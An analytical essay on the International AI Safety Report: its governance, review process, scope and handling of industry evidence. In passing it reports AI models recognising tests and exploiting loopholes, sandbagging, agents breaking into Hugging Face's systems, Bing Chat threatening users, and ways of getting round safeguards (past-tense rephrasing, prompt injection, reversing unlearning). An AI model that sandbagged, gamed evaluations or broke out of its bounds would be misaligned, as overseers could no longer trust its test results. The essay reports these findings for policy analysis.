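# The International AI Safety Report as a channel from test results to governments

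## What the Report is and how to judge a channel of evidence

The International AI Safety Report (the Report) is a series of publications in which independent experts summarise for governments the research on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how people can manage those risks. General-purpose AI means AI models and systems, such as the language models behind chatbots and coding assistants, that can perform a wide variety of tasks. The UK government commissioned the series after the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs it. Two full editions have come out, the 2025 Report in January 2025 and the 2026 Report in February 2026.

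Governments need a summary of this kind because AI test results are scattered. Developers publish some of their results in long technical documents when they release a model. University groups post theirs as preprints (papers put online before peer review). State bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models and also houses the Report's secretariat, publish their own findings. An official who wants to know whether a new model makes some kind of attack easier has to find all of these, notice that they used different tests under different conditions, and decide which to believe. Few officials have the time or training to do this. In the 2026 Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that policymakers face a "patchwork of benchmarks and sources". A benchmark is a standard set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring. They also say that their own summary, like others,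 goes out of date as the field moves.

Some evidence is never published, so no summary of published research can include it. Developers keep many internal test results private, partly to protect trade secrets, and governments can be just as secretive. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #79*, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, that the White House announced a framework for evaluating the most advanced models in August 2026 but did not release it publicly.

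### Kinds of test, and where the results appear

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do or how it behaves. Researchers can run one before or after a model's release. Bengio and colleagues cite an evaluation in which AI models answered questions about everyday life in different countries. The models got 79% of the questions right for the United States and 12% for Ethiopia.

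A pre-deployment test is an evaluation run before a model's release, while the result can still change whether or how the developer releases it. In a recent case, OpenAI at first gave GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners" because the US government had asked for a chance to assess the model's capabilities, then opened it to the public on 9 July 2026, according to *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026).

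A system card is a document in which a developer publishes its own test results for a model. The 2026 Report cites many system cards, including Anthropic's 2025 card for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the first weeks after a model's release, the only public results are often in its system card, which comes from the company that sells the model.

An uplift study measures how much better people do a task with AI than without it. It needs a comparison group, such as people who are allowed to search the internet but not to use the model. The result can be negative. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, experienced programmers took 19% longer on complex coding tasks when they used the AI tools of the time, but believed the tools had sped them up. A test of the model alone would have missed this slowdown, because it would have measured the code but not the time people spent waiting for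 it, checking it and repairing it.

### The series and its questions

| Date | Publication | Pages | References | Contributors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Mandate at the Bletchley Park summit | – | – | 30 nations |
| 17 May 2024 | Interim report | 132 | 861 | 75 experts |
| 29 January 2025 | 2025 Report | 298 | 1,366 | 96 experts |
| 15 October 2025 | First Key Update | 32 | 168 | 18 writers, with the Chair and advisers |
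| 25 November 2025 | Second Key Update | 28 | 175 | 13 writers, with the Chair and advisers |
| 3 February 2026 | 2026 Report | 220 | 1,451 | over 100 experts |

The interim report, Bengio (2024), *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, was a first attempt, ready in time for the AI summit in Seoul. Key Updates are short reports between full editions. Their exact dates come from two Australian Government web pages, *First key update* (2025) and *Second key update* (2025). The 2025 Report lists 96 experts, which the UK government's page for it, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), rounds up to 100.

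The page counts in the table include the bibliography, so they slightly understate how much the Report was shortened. The main text and glossary fell from about 229 pages in 2025 to 156 in 2026, a cut of roughly a third, while the list of references grew. The executive summary shrank from ten pages to three, which probably matters more to a minister's adviser with one free evening than any other figure in the table.

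Each full edition addresses three questions. In Bengio (2025), *International AI Safety Report*, they are what general-purpose AI can do, what risks are associated with it, and what techniques exist to mitigate those risks. The 2026 Report covers what general-purpose AI can do today and how its capabilities might change, what *emerging* risks it poses, and what approaches to managing risk exist *and how effective they are*. "Emerging" narrows the scope to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, so the 2026 Report leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which had their own sections in 2025. The third question is now much harder to answer, because it requires test results showing whether safeguards work as well as a list of them.

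### The evidence dilemma

Both editions justify the Report by what the writers call the evidence dilemma. AI systems change within months, but researchers need longer to gather and assess evidence about their effects. A government that acts early, on weak evidence, may adopt measures that prove useless or harmful and may be hard to remove. If it waits for firm evidence, the harm may happen first. Bengio added in 2025 that after a sudden leap in capabilities, waiting could make mitigation impossible. The United Nations' scientific panel on AI, which Bengio co-chairs, described much the same dilemma in July 2026, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

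Developers have already had to decide what to do when test results are inconclusive. According to the Second Key Update of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each released new models with stronger safeguards during 2025 because their pre-deployment tests could not rule out that the models would help someone make biological weapons. None of the three had shown that the danger was real, but they treated the uncertainty as sufficient reason to act.

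A company or a regulator can soften the dilemma by deciding in advance that a certain test result will trigger a certain safeguard, or by requiring a developer to produce evidence of safety before release. Either arrangement spares officials from restarting the argument with each new model, but it also makes decisions depend heavily on the tests.

The 2026 Report is more specific than its predecessor about the causes of the dilemma. Bengio and colleagues trace it to gaps in scientific understanding and to what they call information asymmetries, meaning that developers know things about their systems that outsiders do not. A synthesis can only partly address either. It can gather public results and assess how far they agree. It can also identify experiments that nobody has run, but others have to run them. If a company has run an experiment and kept the result private, a disclosure rule or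 a private agreement is needed to obtain it, not better summarising.

### The evaluation gap

The Report uses the term "evaluation gap" for the failure of pre-deployment tests to predict reliably how useful or risky a system will be in the real world. Tests often overstate usefulness because benchmarks leave out the complications of an actual job. They can also understate danger because testers did not anticipate a problem that later occurs.

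Bengio and colleagues give several reasons for the gap. Some benchmarks don't measure what they are meant to, because a model may pick the right answer in a multiple-choice test by a shortcut or may have seen the questions during training. A model can also score well and still behave badly in use. In one study, researchers adjusted language models to sound warmer, and the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing a user's false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the more reliable versions. Finally, no test covers everything users will try. For example, researchers got past some models' safety training just by rephrasing a harmful request in the past tense.

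The 2025 Report described this problem before it had a name, warning that assessments miss hazards and misjudge capabilities because test conditions differ from the real world. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a reply from the field of system safety, quotes that warning and finds it unsurprising, because technical measures are typically not meant to capture the context in which people use a system. The remedy is disputed. If the gap comes from poor test design, then the more rigorous "evaluation science" that Bengio and colleagues describe should narrow it. If it comes from testing a model apart from the people and institutions around it, better benchmarks will help only a little, and governments should put more of their effort into watching systems in use. The evidence so far partly supports both views. New test questions can fix the problem of leaked ones, but no set of exam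 questions would have shown how the programmers lost their time.

The gap matters especially for a synthesis. Reading more studies usually helps when their errors are independent, because those errors tend to cancel out, but errors from a shared weakness do not. If twenty benchmarks all leave out the real user, their results will agree with one another, and a summary of them will look stronger than it is.

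### Relevant, credible, legitimate

One useful test of a document like the Report comes from environmental research. *Knowledge Systems for Sustainable Development* (Cash et al., 2003) examined how scientific knowledge does or does not reach decision-makers, and concluded that an assessment is likely to have influence when its users find it relevant, credible and legitimate. An assessment is relevant ("salient" in the paper) if it answers a question its users have while the answer is still useful. It is credible if its evidence and arguments meet scientific standards. It is legitimate if the people who made it treated differing interests and values fairly, and users can see that they did.

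All three qualities depend on the reader. A report by the best security researchers at a single AI company could be credible, and a foreign ministry on another continent might still refuse to rely on it. Cash and colleagues also found that strengthening one quality often weakens another. For example, a longer review makes a report more credible but delays it, and involving more parties makes it more legitimate but may make its wording blander.

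The Report's design shows these trade-offs. It makes no policy recommendations, which helps governments that disagree about regulation to accept the same text but doesn't tell officials what to do next. It draws on advisers nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations, which supports its legitimacy. The narrower scope of the 2026 Report gives more room to the risks that officials find hardest to assess, but makes it less useful to a data protection authority, because it no longer covers data protection. The Report's relevance also varies between countries. In a foreword to the 2026 Report, India's minister for electronics and information technology, Ashwini Vaishnaw, ties AI safety for India and the Global South to inclusion and institutional readiness, and asks for fair access to computing power and data, little of which depends on the results of pre-deployment tests.

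### Use, and the appearance of use

The test of Cash and colleagues concerns the document and its readers, but not what the readers then do. Carol Weiss, an American scholar who studied how officials use social research, showed in *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* (1979) that "using" research can mean several different things. Later writers commonly reduce these to three. Instrumental use changes a decision, as when a regulator rewrites a rule because of a finding. Conceptual use changes how people think about a problem, perhaps years before any decision. Symbolic use means citing evidence to support a position one already holds.

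Weiss thought that research most often influences policy by the slow conceptual route. She saw a drawback in this, since wrong and outdated ideas spread in the same way as sound ones. She also described a tactical use, in which officials cite ongoing research as a reason to put off a decision. Officials could easily use the Report this way, because another edition is always coming.

An invented case illustrates how a report can be widely cited without changing what a law requires. In January, a government drafts a law that lets a developer sell an AI system once it has passed a safety test of the developer's own choosing. In February, an international synthesis finds that such tests predict real-world harm poorly. The minister quotes it in eleven speeches as proof that the country takes AI safety seriously, and the opposition quotes it in reply. Newspapers run two hundred articles about it,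 and the ministry adds an approving reference to the bill's preamble. In October, parliament passes the law with every operative clause unchanged since January, including the one that accepts a single test as proof, which contradicts the synthesis's main finding.

Meanwhile, an official in the same country's health service reads one chapter of the synthesis and rewrites the purchasing rules so that a hospital must try any AI tool on its own wards for three months before paying for it. This is instrumental use, but a search for the synthesis's title would miss it because she cites no sources.

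The two stories differ on whether the decision would have come out differently without the document. Citation counts cannot settle that. Drafts from before and after publication can help, when a government releases them, and so can testimony from the people who wrote them. Conceptual use is even harder to establish, because people seldom remember where they picked up an idea. The best sign may be a change in the questions they ask. For example, members of a parliamentary committee might stop asking a developer for its model's score and start asking what happened when people used the model.

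## Commissioning, writing and reviewing the Report

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the procedure for producing the Report in 33 short paragraphs. These rules formally govern only the interim report and the 2025 Report, but the 2026 Report describes a very similar procedure. Ministers announced the rules in the UK government's *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report* and named the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) as an inspiration. The IPCC is the United Nations body that has assessed climate science for governments since 1988. The British rules omit the IPCC's best-known step, in which governments go through the summary line by line.

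### Commissioning and hosting

The UK chose the Chair itself, as host of the Bletchley Park summit. The rules contain no procedure for choosing or replacing a Chair, and no budget. The UK's visible contribution is most of the secretariat, the office that recruits writers, convenes meetings and collects comments. The Crown also owns the copyright. On its page for the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, the UK government promised to provide the secretariat until the participating countries agree on a long-term international home, and a year later AISI still housed the secretariat.

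The alternative is an international host. The Carnegie Endowment (2023), an American think tank, published a proposal for a standing panel with worldwide membership and protection from political interference. A later Carnegie analysis (2024) considered three possible hosts for a report on advanced AI: the network of national AI safety institutes, whose own future was uncertain; the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which has done similar work but has a rather exclusive membership; and the International Science Council, which is less geopolitically contentious. It warned against having the UN run both this report and a broader one on AI, because the report on advanced AI could lose speed, focus and independence. A single national host can start at once, as Britain did, but the report then depends on one government's continued interest, and officials elsewhere may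 see it as a British document.

### The Chair and the writers

The Chair decides the Report's scope, the membership of the writing group and the content, down to the wording of the final version. He also appoints the senior advisers. The secretariat handles recruitment and may advise him on it. Under the rules, the experts should have a breadth of views and, where relevant, diverse backgrounds, but the Chair judges whether they do.

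*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) describes how the IPCC selects its authors. Governments and organisations nominate experts, and a bureau then chooses among them, considering expertise, region, gender, discipline and type of institution. The UN used a more political process for its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel). According to the United Nations Information Center, the General Assembly voted in February 2026 to appoint the panel's 40 members for three years. Nomination and election give more governments a stake in the team and make its selection less dependent on whom one person knows. Appointment by a Chair is faster, and the interim International AI Safety Report came out 15 weeks after the rules did.

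So far Bengio has chosen a team that includes people who disagree with one another, though another Chair could choose differently under the same rules. The 2026 Report's writers include Stephen Casper, who argues that thin evidence is a reason for some kinds of regulation, and Sayash Kapoor, co-author of a book that dismisses any estimate of the probability of risk from artificial general intelligence as meaningless. Kapoor's co-author, Arvind Narayanan, is a senior adviser.

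### What the governments' experts may do

Governments take part through the Expert Advisory Panel, to which each participating country and international organisation nominates one person. The July 2025 list of Bengio's advisers includes professors, chief scientific advisers, ministry officials, the chief technology officer of Sony and a lawyer from the US Department of Commerce. The United States is missing from the list in the 2026 Report. Bengio chairs the panel, which meets at least twice for each edition and comments on drafts. Its members are also supposed to promote the findings at home.

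Panel members cannot approve, amend or veto anything. The 2026 Report describes the panel's contribution as "technical feedback only" and adds that it endorses no particular policy. Official descriptions have sometimes suggested a larger role. The UK government wrote that the panel "oversaw" the interim report, and Bengio said in 2024 that the countries behind the Bletchley Declaration would all take part in the writing. A minister who relied on those descriptions would overestimate what the nominee could do.

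An active nominee can still bring in more reviewers. Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's member, told Silicon Republic (*‘The stakes are high’*, 2025) that he worked as a conduit for the country's AI experts. This role may be more useful than a vote to a small state without its own testing institute.

### Review, disagreement and dissent

For the 2026 Report, outside specialists reviewed early drafts of the parts in their fields. A consolidated draft then went to the Expert Advisory Panel, the senior advisers, and representatives of companies and civil society. The writers, chapter leads, lead writers and Chair considered the comments and used those they found appropriate.

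When panel members disagree, the Chair and the secretariat try to bring them to a consensus. If meetings don't produce one, the Chair decides. The panel then sees a near-final version, and any member who still objects may have the objection noted in a footnote or an appendix. Under the rules, writers and outside reviewers do not have this right.

The interim report includes two such notes, both from Seoighe. He found its general tone excessively negative and feared that policymakers would conclude the outlook was bleak whatever they did. He also asked for more on social effects, such as effects on education and democratic processes, and called the lack of attention to human rights assessments a significant omission. Neither full edition lists a section of differing views in its table of contents. Perhaps the later drafts satisfied everyone, or members stopped thinking a note was worth the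 trouble. It is hard for outsiders to tell, because the rules do not require the secretariat to publish reviewers' comments or the replies to them. According to Bommasani, IPCC reports include dissenting comments from both authors and reviewers.

### Who approves the wording

While the UN was still designing its panel, three researchers connected with Oxford proposed another arrangement, in which experts would draft an annual report and a council of 40 member states would vote on it (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025, *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*). The table compares this plan with the procedures in use.

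| | The Report | IPCC summary | Oxford proposal | UN Panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the experts | The Chair | A bureau, from nominations | UN Secretary-General, with the council's approval | UN General Assembly |
| Who settles the wording | The Chair | Governments, line by line, with a veto for scientists | The council, by two-thirds if it cannot agree | The experts, by broad consensus |
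| Where dissent appears | Footnote or appendix, for advisory panel members | Comments from authors and reviewers | Footnotes, for any member state | A general disclaimer |
| Pace | About yearly | Six assessments in 37 years | Yearly | Yearly |

Suppose a draft contains the sentence "Users can cheaply remove the safeguards from open-weight models" (models that anyone can download and modify), and a government whose companies release such models objects. At the IPCC, that government could block the sentence until the other governments agreed to a milder one, though the scientists could refuse a false version. On the Oxford council, it would need 26 allies to change the sentence. Under the Report's process, the government's nominee can argue with Bengio and, if he is not persuaded, ask for a footnote.

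Line-by-line approval gives governments ownership of the result. Once they have endorsed an IPCC summary, they are not supposed to reopen its content in the UN climate negotiations, and Bommasani cites research that found it has a "perceived binding force". But the process takes time and loses some content. Bommasani also reports the criticism that seeking consensus leads the IPCC to favour expected, quantified outcomes over more extreme possibilities. This could be especially damaging in AI, because experts disagree most about the extreme risks, which are the ones governments asked the Report to examine.

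Morse and colleagues chose a two-thirds vote because unanimity would take too long for a yearly report. The experts' text stands by default, and if all 40 states vote, 14 can block an amendment to it or approval of the whole report. Scientists have no veto, so 27 governments could replace a finding that every expert on the drafting committee supports. Morse and colleagues accept this risk because support from member states would bring the report more publicity and influence on policy.

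The UN did not adopt this procedure. In a disclaimer to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* (2026), the members write that they had full discretion over the content and broadly agree with it, though no one has to endorse every point. Both of the international assessments now running therefore let experts decide the final text. That seems better for a yearly report on a field that changes within months. A government that dislikes a finding can point out that it never signed it, but it also had no power to remove it. As a compromise, the panel could try to agree on the short executive summary alone, in a session of fixed length, and keep the Chair's text wherever it failed to agree.

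### The rule against recommendations

The rules require the Report to stay neutral on policy and forbid it to make recommendations. The IPCC similarly describes its work as policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive. The main argument for the rule is that the governments involved disagree so much. The Expert Advisory Panel has members from China, the European Union and the United Arab Emirates, and the writers also disagree about regulation. If the Report recommended licensing for AI developers, a government that opposed licensing would have a reason to reject the evidence along with the advice. Recommendations would also depend partly on value judgments, such as whether a small chance of a disaster justifies delaying a useful medical tool by a year, and computer scientists have no special authority over values.

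Evidence is hard to separate from advice in practice. In the conclusion to the interim report, Bengio and the other contributors invoked the precautionary principle and wrote that it implied an urgent need to put resources into understanding and addressing the risks. The 2026 Report examines how effective different safeguards are, and any answer will sound like advice to someone choosing between them. *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, a news item from the International Institute for Sustainable Development, said that the 2026 Report "recommends" layering several safeguards.

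A more serious criticism is that neutrality favours waiting. The best source for this criticism is *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025), although it was written to answer politicians, investors and academics who wanted governments to meet a high standard of evidence before regulating AI. The paper argues that the available evidence is skewed. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in 2023, for example, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the failure. Researchers study harms that are easy to measure more than those that are hard to measure. Unprecedented accidents leave no data in advance, and the space shuttle Challenger had flown nine times before it exploded. A government that insists on strong evidence will therefore systematically neglect some risks. The paper adds that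 the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used demands for more proof to delay regulation.

The argument also applies fairly directly to the Report. When a synthesis finds that evidence on a risk is limited and gives no advice on what to do in the meantime, existing policy stays in place, which can help one side even if the wording is neutral. Existing policy on general-purpose AI consists mostly of voluntary measures, as the 2026 Report notes.

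Casper and colleagues resolve the difficulty by distinguishing two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, as a ban on an ingredient does for food. Process regulation governs how they do it, as a requirement to print nutrition facts does. Thin evidence can be a fair reason to postpone a ban, but it is a reason to adopt process rules quickly, because these produce the missing evidence. Casper and colleagues list 15 such measures, including a register of advanced models, risk assessments by outsiders and compulsory incident reports. They answer the objection that these would burden developers by saying that leading companies have already promised to do the most demanding ones. Another objection is that the measures would lead to heavier regulation later, which they say would happen only if the new information persuaded people.

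Defenders of the Report's neutrality can reply that it doesn't hide the risk of delay, since both editions present waiting as one of the two risky options in the evidence dilemma. They can also argue that building consensus is a job for another forum. Bommasani, a Stanford researcher who writes for the Report alongside Casper, wants it to remain a synthesis of evidence. He thinks the research conference NeurIPS should build scientific consensus on questions such as which evaluations count as the state of the art. Even a process rule requires a judgement about which burdens are acceptable. Casper and colleagues call the risk of some unnecessary paperwork "practically negligible" compared with the dangers of AI, but a small company or a poor country's regulator might disagree.

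These replies answer the demand for recommendations better than they answer the complaint about waiting. The Report could do more about that complaint without breaking its rule by treating measures that produce evidence as a subject of research. For example, it could examine how much compulsory incident reporting in aviation revealed that voluntary reporting had missed. That finding would help a government decide whether to require incident reporting, without recommending that it do so.

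### A secretariat inside a testing institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has combined its testing with work on the Report from the beginning. Its *Third progress report* announced the Report's principles and the start of pre-deployment testing in a single sentence, and a 2024 AISI post presented the interim report as "Product 3" of the institute's own work. Outsiders sometimes fail to distinguish the Report from the institute's work. *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks*, an article in the trade magazine Security Management, names the institute as the Report's publisher.

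This matters because the Report has to judge how far governments can trust pre-deployment tests, including AISI's own. The secretariat advises the Chair on whom to recruit, collates the panel's comments and coordinates the resulting edits. These tasks don't give it a vote on the content, but because it handles every comment, it can influence which ones get attention. AISI also needs AI companies to cooperate to get early access to their models, so it has some reason to avoid offending them.

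The main safeguard against British influence is the Chair's final say. In the 2025 Report, Bengio, the Chair, writes that the UK government agreed to "complete independence" for the scientists. Mila, the Quebec AI institute where Bengio works, shares the secretariat. It accounted for two of the ten people named in 2025 and five of the 14 named in 2026. This growth reduces British influence, but it increases the Chair's influence rather than that of a neutral party.

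The UK government states that neither industry nor governments influenced the content of the 2025 Report. Nothing in the Report's rules or lists of contributors contradicts this, but they would not reveal private pressure on a writer. The text is slightly better evidence of independence. The 2026 Report lists among the main developments since 2025 that reliable pre-deployment testing has become harder, because models more often recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. An institute using its position to protect its reputation would have had good reason to soften that passage.

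### Companies as reviewers

Bengio kept companies out of the interim report to avoid conflicts of interest. In the same document, he explained that he would now invite them because they had driven most of the recent progress and also did research on assessing and reducing risks, which the Report cited. Fourteen industry reviewers, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, commented on the 2025 Report. The 2026 Report had 18, and OpenAI had joined them.

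A developer that reviews the Report can correct a mistaken description of its model, and may know of a test that academics have missed. It can also press for gentler language about its products, and it has more staff for this than a charity does. Companies publish much of the evidence the Report uses, so reviewing it gives them a second chance to shape what it says. But the Report names its reviewers, nobody has to accept their comments, and civil society groups outnumber companies. The 2026 list has about 30 such groups, though that count includes NASSCOM, the trade association of India's technology industry.

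Morse and colleagues would bar anyone with current ties to industry or government from the central drafting committee. They would give companies an advisory council that could add footnotes if its members were unanimous, so that readers could see what the companies objected to. This would exclude from the committee many of the people who best understand the newest systems, because they work for the companies that build them.

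Private interests can also influence the Report through its experts. The rules call for transparency about contributors' interests, but the Report's lists give little more than each person's employer, with an occasional note that someone later moved to a company. Casper and colleagues complain that a well-known article on evidence-based AI policy did not disclose the commercial affiliations of five of its 17 authors. Two of those five were senior advisers to the 2025 Report, which lists only their academic employers. Other scientific bodies require more. According to Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, the European Medicines Agency puts individual declarations in a searchable database, the World Health Organization discloses members' interests ahead of meetings and reports, and the IPCC has a standing committee that examines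 members' interests in confidence. Publishing declarations, along with the reviewers' comments and the writers' replies, would let outsiders check the Report's claim of independence and would take little effort.

### The narrower scope of 2026

The Chair had the power to restrict the 2026 Report to "emerging risks". Bengio writes that he and his colleagues decided to do so after extensive consultation. He argues that careful analysis is most valuable at the frontier of AI capabilities, where uncertainty is greatest, and that a narrower Report would complement other work, particularly the UN Panel's. The Bletchley Declaration offers some support for this scope because it singled out risks at the frontier, but it also recognised human rights, fairness and privacy.

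Besides the sections on bias, privacy, copyright and the environment, the Report dropped its 2025 sections on the concentration of the AI market in a few companies and on the gap between countries in AI research and development. It kept its section on effects on jobs and added one on risks to human autonomy. It isn't obvious why losing a job to an AI model counts as an emerging risk but a discriminatory decision by the same model does not.

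The change also reversed an earlier promise. In 2024 Bengio had said that the next report would cover the environment in more detail and that he wanted more on the global AI divide, and the 2025 Report had a section on each. Seoighe's dissent had asked for more on society and human rights. Readers who care about these subjects can object that uncertainty is a poor test of what governments need to know. A well-documented harm that affects millions of people may deserve a summary more than a speculative one, because officials could act on it immediately. The best answer is that evidence on bias or privacy already reaches governments through other channels, such as data protection authorities, while few other bodies can assess whether a model might help to make a weapon.

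The division of labour with the UN Panel has worked only in part. The Panel does cover the topics the Report dropped. According to Xinhua, its preliminary report spans seven domains, including the environment, human rights and economic effects. But the 2026 Report came out nine days before the Panel's members began their term, and the Panel published nothing until July. Its first thematic brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), then took up a subject the Report already covers. It examines how AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and what this implies about losing control of more capable agents. Governments now have two expert assessments of loss of control, but Bengio led both, so agreement between them is weaker confirmation than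 it appears.

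## Choosing and weighing test results

The 2026 Report could cite almost any public evidence, since the only general condition Bengio and colleagues state is that it was published before December 2025. They describe this evidence as a broad range of scientific, technical and socioeconomic work. Neither their introduction nor their account of the review process requires peer review, a minimum sample size or access to the data behind a result. The writers judge what is good enough, subject to the reviewers' comments and the Chair's final say.

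### What the writers accept

The reference list reflects this freedom. Of the 86 references that first appear in the section on cyberattacks, 15 are journal articles or conference papers and 29 are preprints. The other 42 include government reports, AISI publications, think-tank papers, blog posts, and AI companies' accounts of how attackers used their models. The writers took the data for a chart on factual accuracy from an online leaderboard.

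A stricter rule that admitted only journal articles and conference papers would have excluded a lot of useful evidence. Peer review can take longer than a model stays current, and system cards never go through it. Under such a rule, the report could not have covered the stronger safeguards against biological misuse that developers adopted in 2025, because the evidence for these comes from the companies' own documents.

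The report can only note that unpublished results are missing. Bengio and colleagues mention, for example, that the Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry consortium, has helped to fund a study of how much AI helps novices with biological tasks but has not yet reported the results. Governments often classify data on how states use AI. Testing whether AI helps people make weapons may also break national security laws or the treaties on biological and chemical weapons, so researchers often substitute harmless tasks such as growing low-risk bacteria. Published evidence is therefore most limited on some of the most dangerous activities, and the report's writers can't fix this by choosing carefully from it.

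### What the asterisk means

The International AI Safety Report puts an asterisk after the numbers of "industry-affiliated references". Bengio and colleagues define these at the head of the reference list as papers that a for-profit AI company published, or papers for which more than half of the authors are affiliated with such a company.

The Second Key Update, published three months earlier in November, used a slightly different definition. It marked a reference with an asterisk if an AI company had published it, or if it was a preprint and at least 50% of its authors were affiliated with a for-profit AI company. A preprint by two company researchers and two academics would therefore get an asterisk under the November wording but not the February one. A journal article written entirely by company researchers would get one under the February wording but probably not the November one.

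The 2026 Report does not always follow its own definition. The main paper on AlphaFold, a system that predicts protein shapes, has no asterisk, although nearly all its authors worked at Google DeepMind. The paper on AlphaMissense, another Google DeepMind system, has none either. Both papers appeared in scientific journals, so whoever placed the asterisks may still have been using the November rule.

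The phrase "for-profit AI company" also produces some odd results. Publications by the Frontier Model Forum have no asterisk, presumably because the Forum is a consortium and not itself a for-profit company. Reports by CrowdStrike and Fortinet do have one, although both companies mainly sell security products and do not develop the leading general-purpose models.

### Counting the asterisks

The table shows what share of the references in three sections of the 2026 Report have an asterisk. The first count includes each reference once per section. The second includes every citation, so a reference cited five times counts five times. Both counts cover boxes, tables and captions as well as the main text.

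| Section | References with an asterisk | Share | Citations with an asterisk | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 32 of 92 | 35% | 61 of 140 | 44% |
| Biological and chemical risks | 18 of 81 | 22% | 39 of 116 | 34% |
| Loss of control | 14 of 81 | 17% | 19 of 116 | 16% |

Most of the sources in each section come from outside industry. Industry's share is lowest for loss of control, partly because that section cites a lot of theory, going back to Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener. The other two sections cite each industry source more often, on average, than each source from outside industry. The averages are 1.9 and 1.3 citations per source for cyberattacks, and 2.2 and 1.2 for biological and chemical risks.

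These shares overstate dependence on AI developers in some ways and understate it in others. Six of the 32 industry references on cyberattacks come from security firms: CrowdStrike, Fortinet, Zscaler, Dragos, Check Point and Palo Alto Networks. If those six had no asterisk, the share would fall to 28%. Adding asterisks to the AlphaFold and AlphaMissense papers would raise the share for biological and chemical risks to 25%. A reference without an asterisk may also depend on a developer in other ways. For example, AISI's tests of whether models could copy themselves to new computers used models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

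A more serious limitation is that the count treats all references as equally important. The section on cyberattacks includes a table assessing how far AI has contributed to recent trends in crime and espionage, and 16 of the table's 19 citations have an asterisk. So do all four references for the finding that groups linked to nation-states use AI to improve their cyber capabilities. The section on biological risks cites one recent uplift study in which AI gave people substantial help compared with the internet alone, and the source is an Anthropic document. An overall share of 22% can therefore hide complete dependence on one company for the finding that matters most to a minister. It would be more useful to count the claims for which every reference has an asterisk.

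An asterisk also doesn't show which way a source might be biased. A company may play down a danger to avoid regulation, or exaggerate it to advertise its model's capabilities. The company may also be the only possible source. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of the work in an intrusion, which outsiders could not easily have observed. Readers should ask whether anyone else could check the claim, and whether anyone has.

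### Why tests mislead

Independent tests need careful weighing too. Shortcuts and leaked questions can make a model look better than it is, but Bengio and colleagues explain that tests can also underestimate a model. A tester may fail to draw out everything the model can do. Outside teams reportedly found greater cyber capabilities in some models than pre-deployment tests had shown, after adding "scaffolding", extra software that helps a model perform a task. In experiments, some models have also scored below their real ability, which researchers call sandbagging. A model may also fail a test at a step that a human working with it could easily have handled.

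Many tests also examine only part of the activity that worries governments. Most cyber evaluations measure isolated skills, while an attacker must carry out a long sequence of steps. Results from tests in which a model can read a program's source code don't reliably apply when attackers can't see it. Biological evaluations generally assess one tool at a time, although a real user could combine several. Bengio and colleagues conclude that it is unclear whether the biological and chemical evaluations overestimate or underestimate the risk.

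The International AI Safety Report also cites a medical study of more than 300,000 real interactions, in which models with strong benchmark results still gave unsafe or ambiguous responses.

Developers often supplement benchmarks with red-teaming, in which people or automated systems attack a model to find weaknesses. This can reveal problems that a fixed test would miss. But the results depend on who is on the team, what instructions they get, how many rounds of attack they make and which tools the model can use. Some researchers doubt that red-teaming gives reproducible results. A red team that finds nothing therefore provides only weak evidence of safety, especially if it had little time or limited access.

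#### Missing standards and uneven disclosure

Few shared standards exist for running these tests or reporting their results. Bengio and colleagues describe research on measuring AI capabilities and real-world impacts as immature and fragmented, and note that benchmark designers often rely on ad hoc procedures and unvalidated metrics.

The Second Key Update reports, from developers' figures, that attackers with ten attempts could succeed about half the time with prompt injection, which means giving a model inputs designed to get around its safeguards. If the ten attempts were independent, the success rate for a single attempt would be 1 − 0.5^(1/10), or about 7%. Two developers with equally strong safeguards could therefore truthfully report 7% and 50%, and a reader who overlooked the number of attempts would wrongly rank one above the other.

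According to Bengio and colleagues, developers also report biological and chemical evaluations in varying detail and sometimes withhold the results because they are sensitive. The Second Key Update describes an OECD analysis of 20 organisations that report on their risk management under a G7 scheme. Most combined measurements with expert judgement, but few disclosed their full methods or systematically checked whether their documented controls matched real-world outcomes.

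Test results from different companies are difficult to compare, since a difference between two results may come from the models or from the way the companies tested them. More open companies are also at a disadvantage, because a developer that publishes a detailed account of its failures gives the report's writers more to cite against it than one that publishes nothing.

#### Whether safeguards work

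Evidence on safeguards is even more limited, though researchers have shown many times that safeguards can fail under deliberate attack. The Second Key Update cites a study that collected over 60,000 successful prompt injections. Other researchers reversed "unlearning", a technique that removes harmful knowledge from a model, by training the model on fewer than 100 examples. Fairly simple editing can also remove or forge the watermarks that identify AI-generated content.

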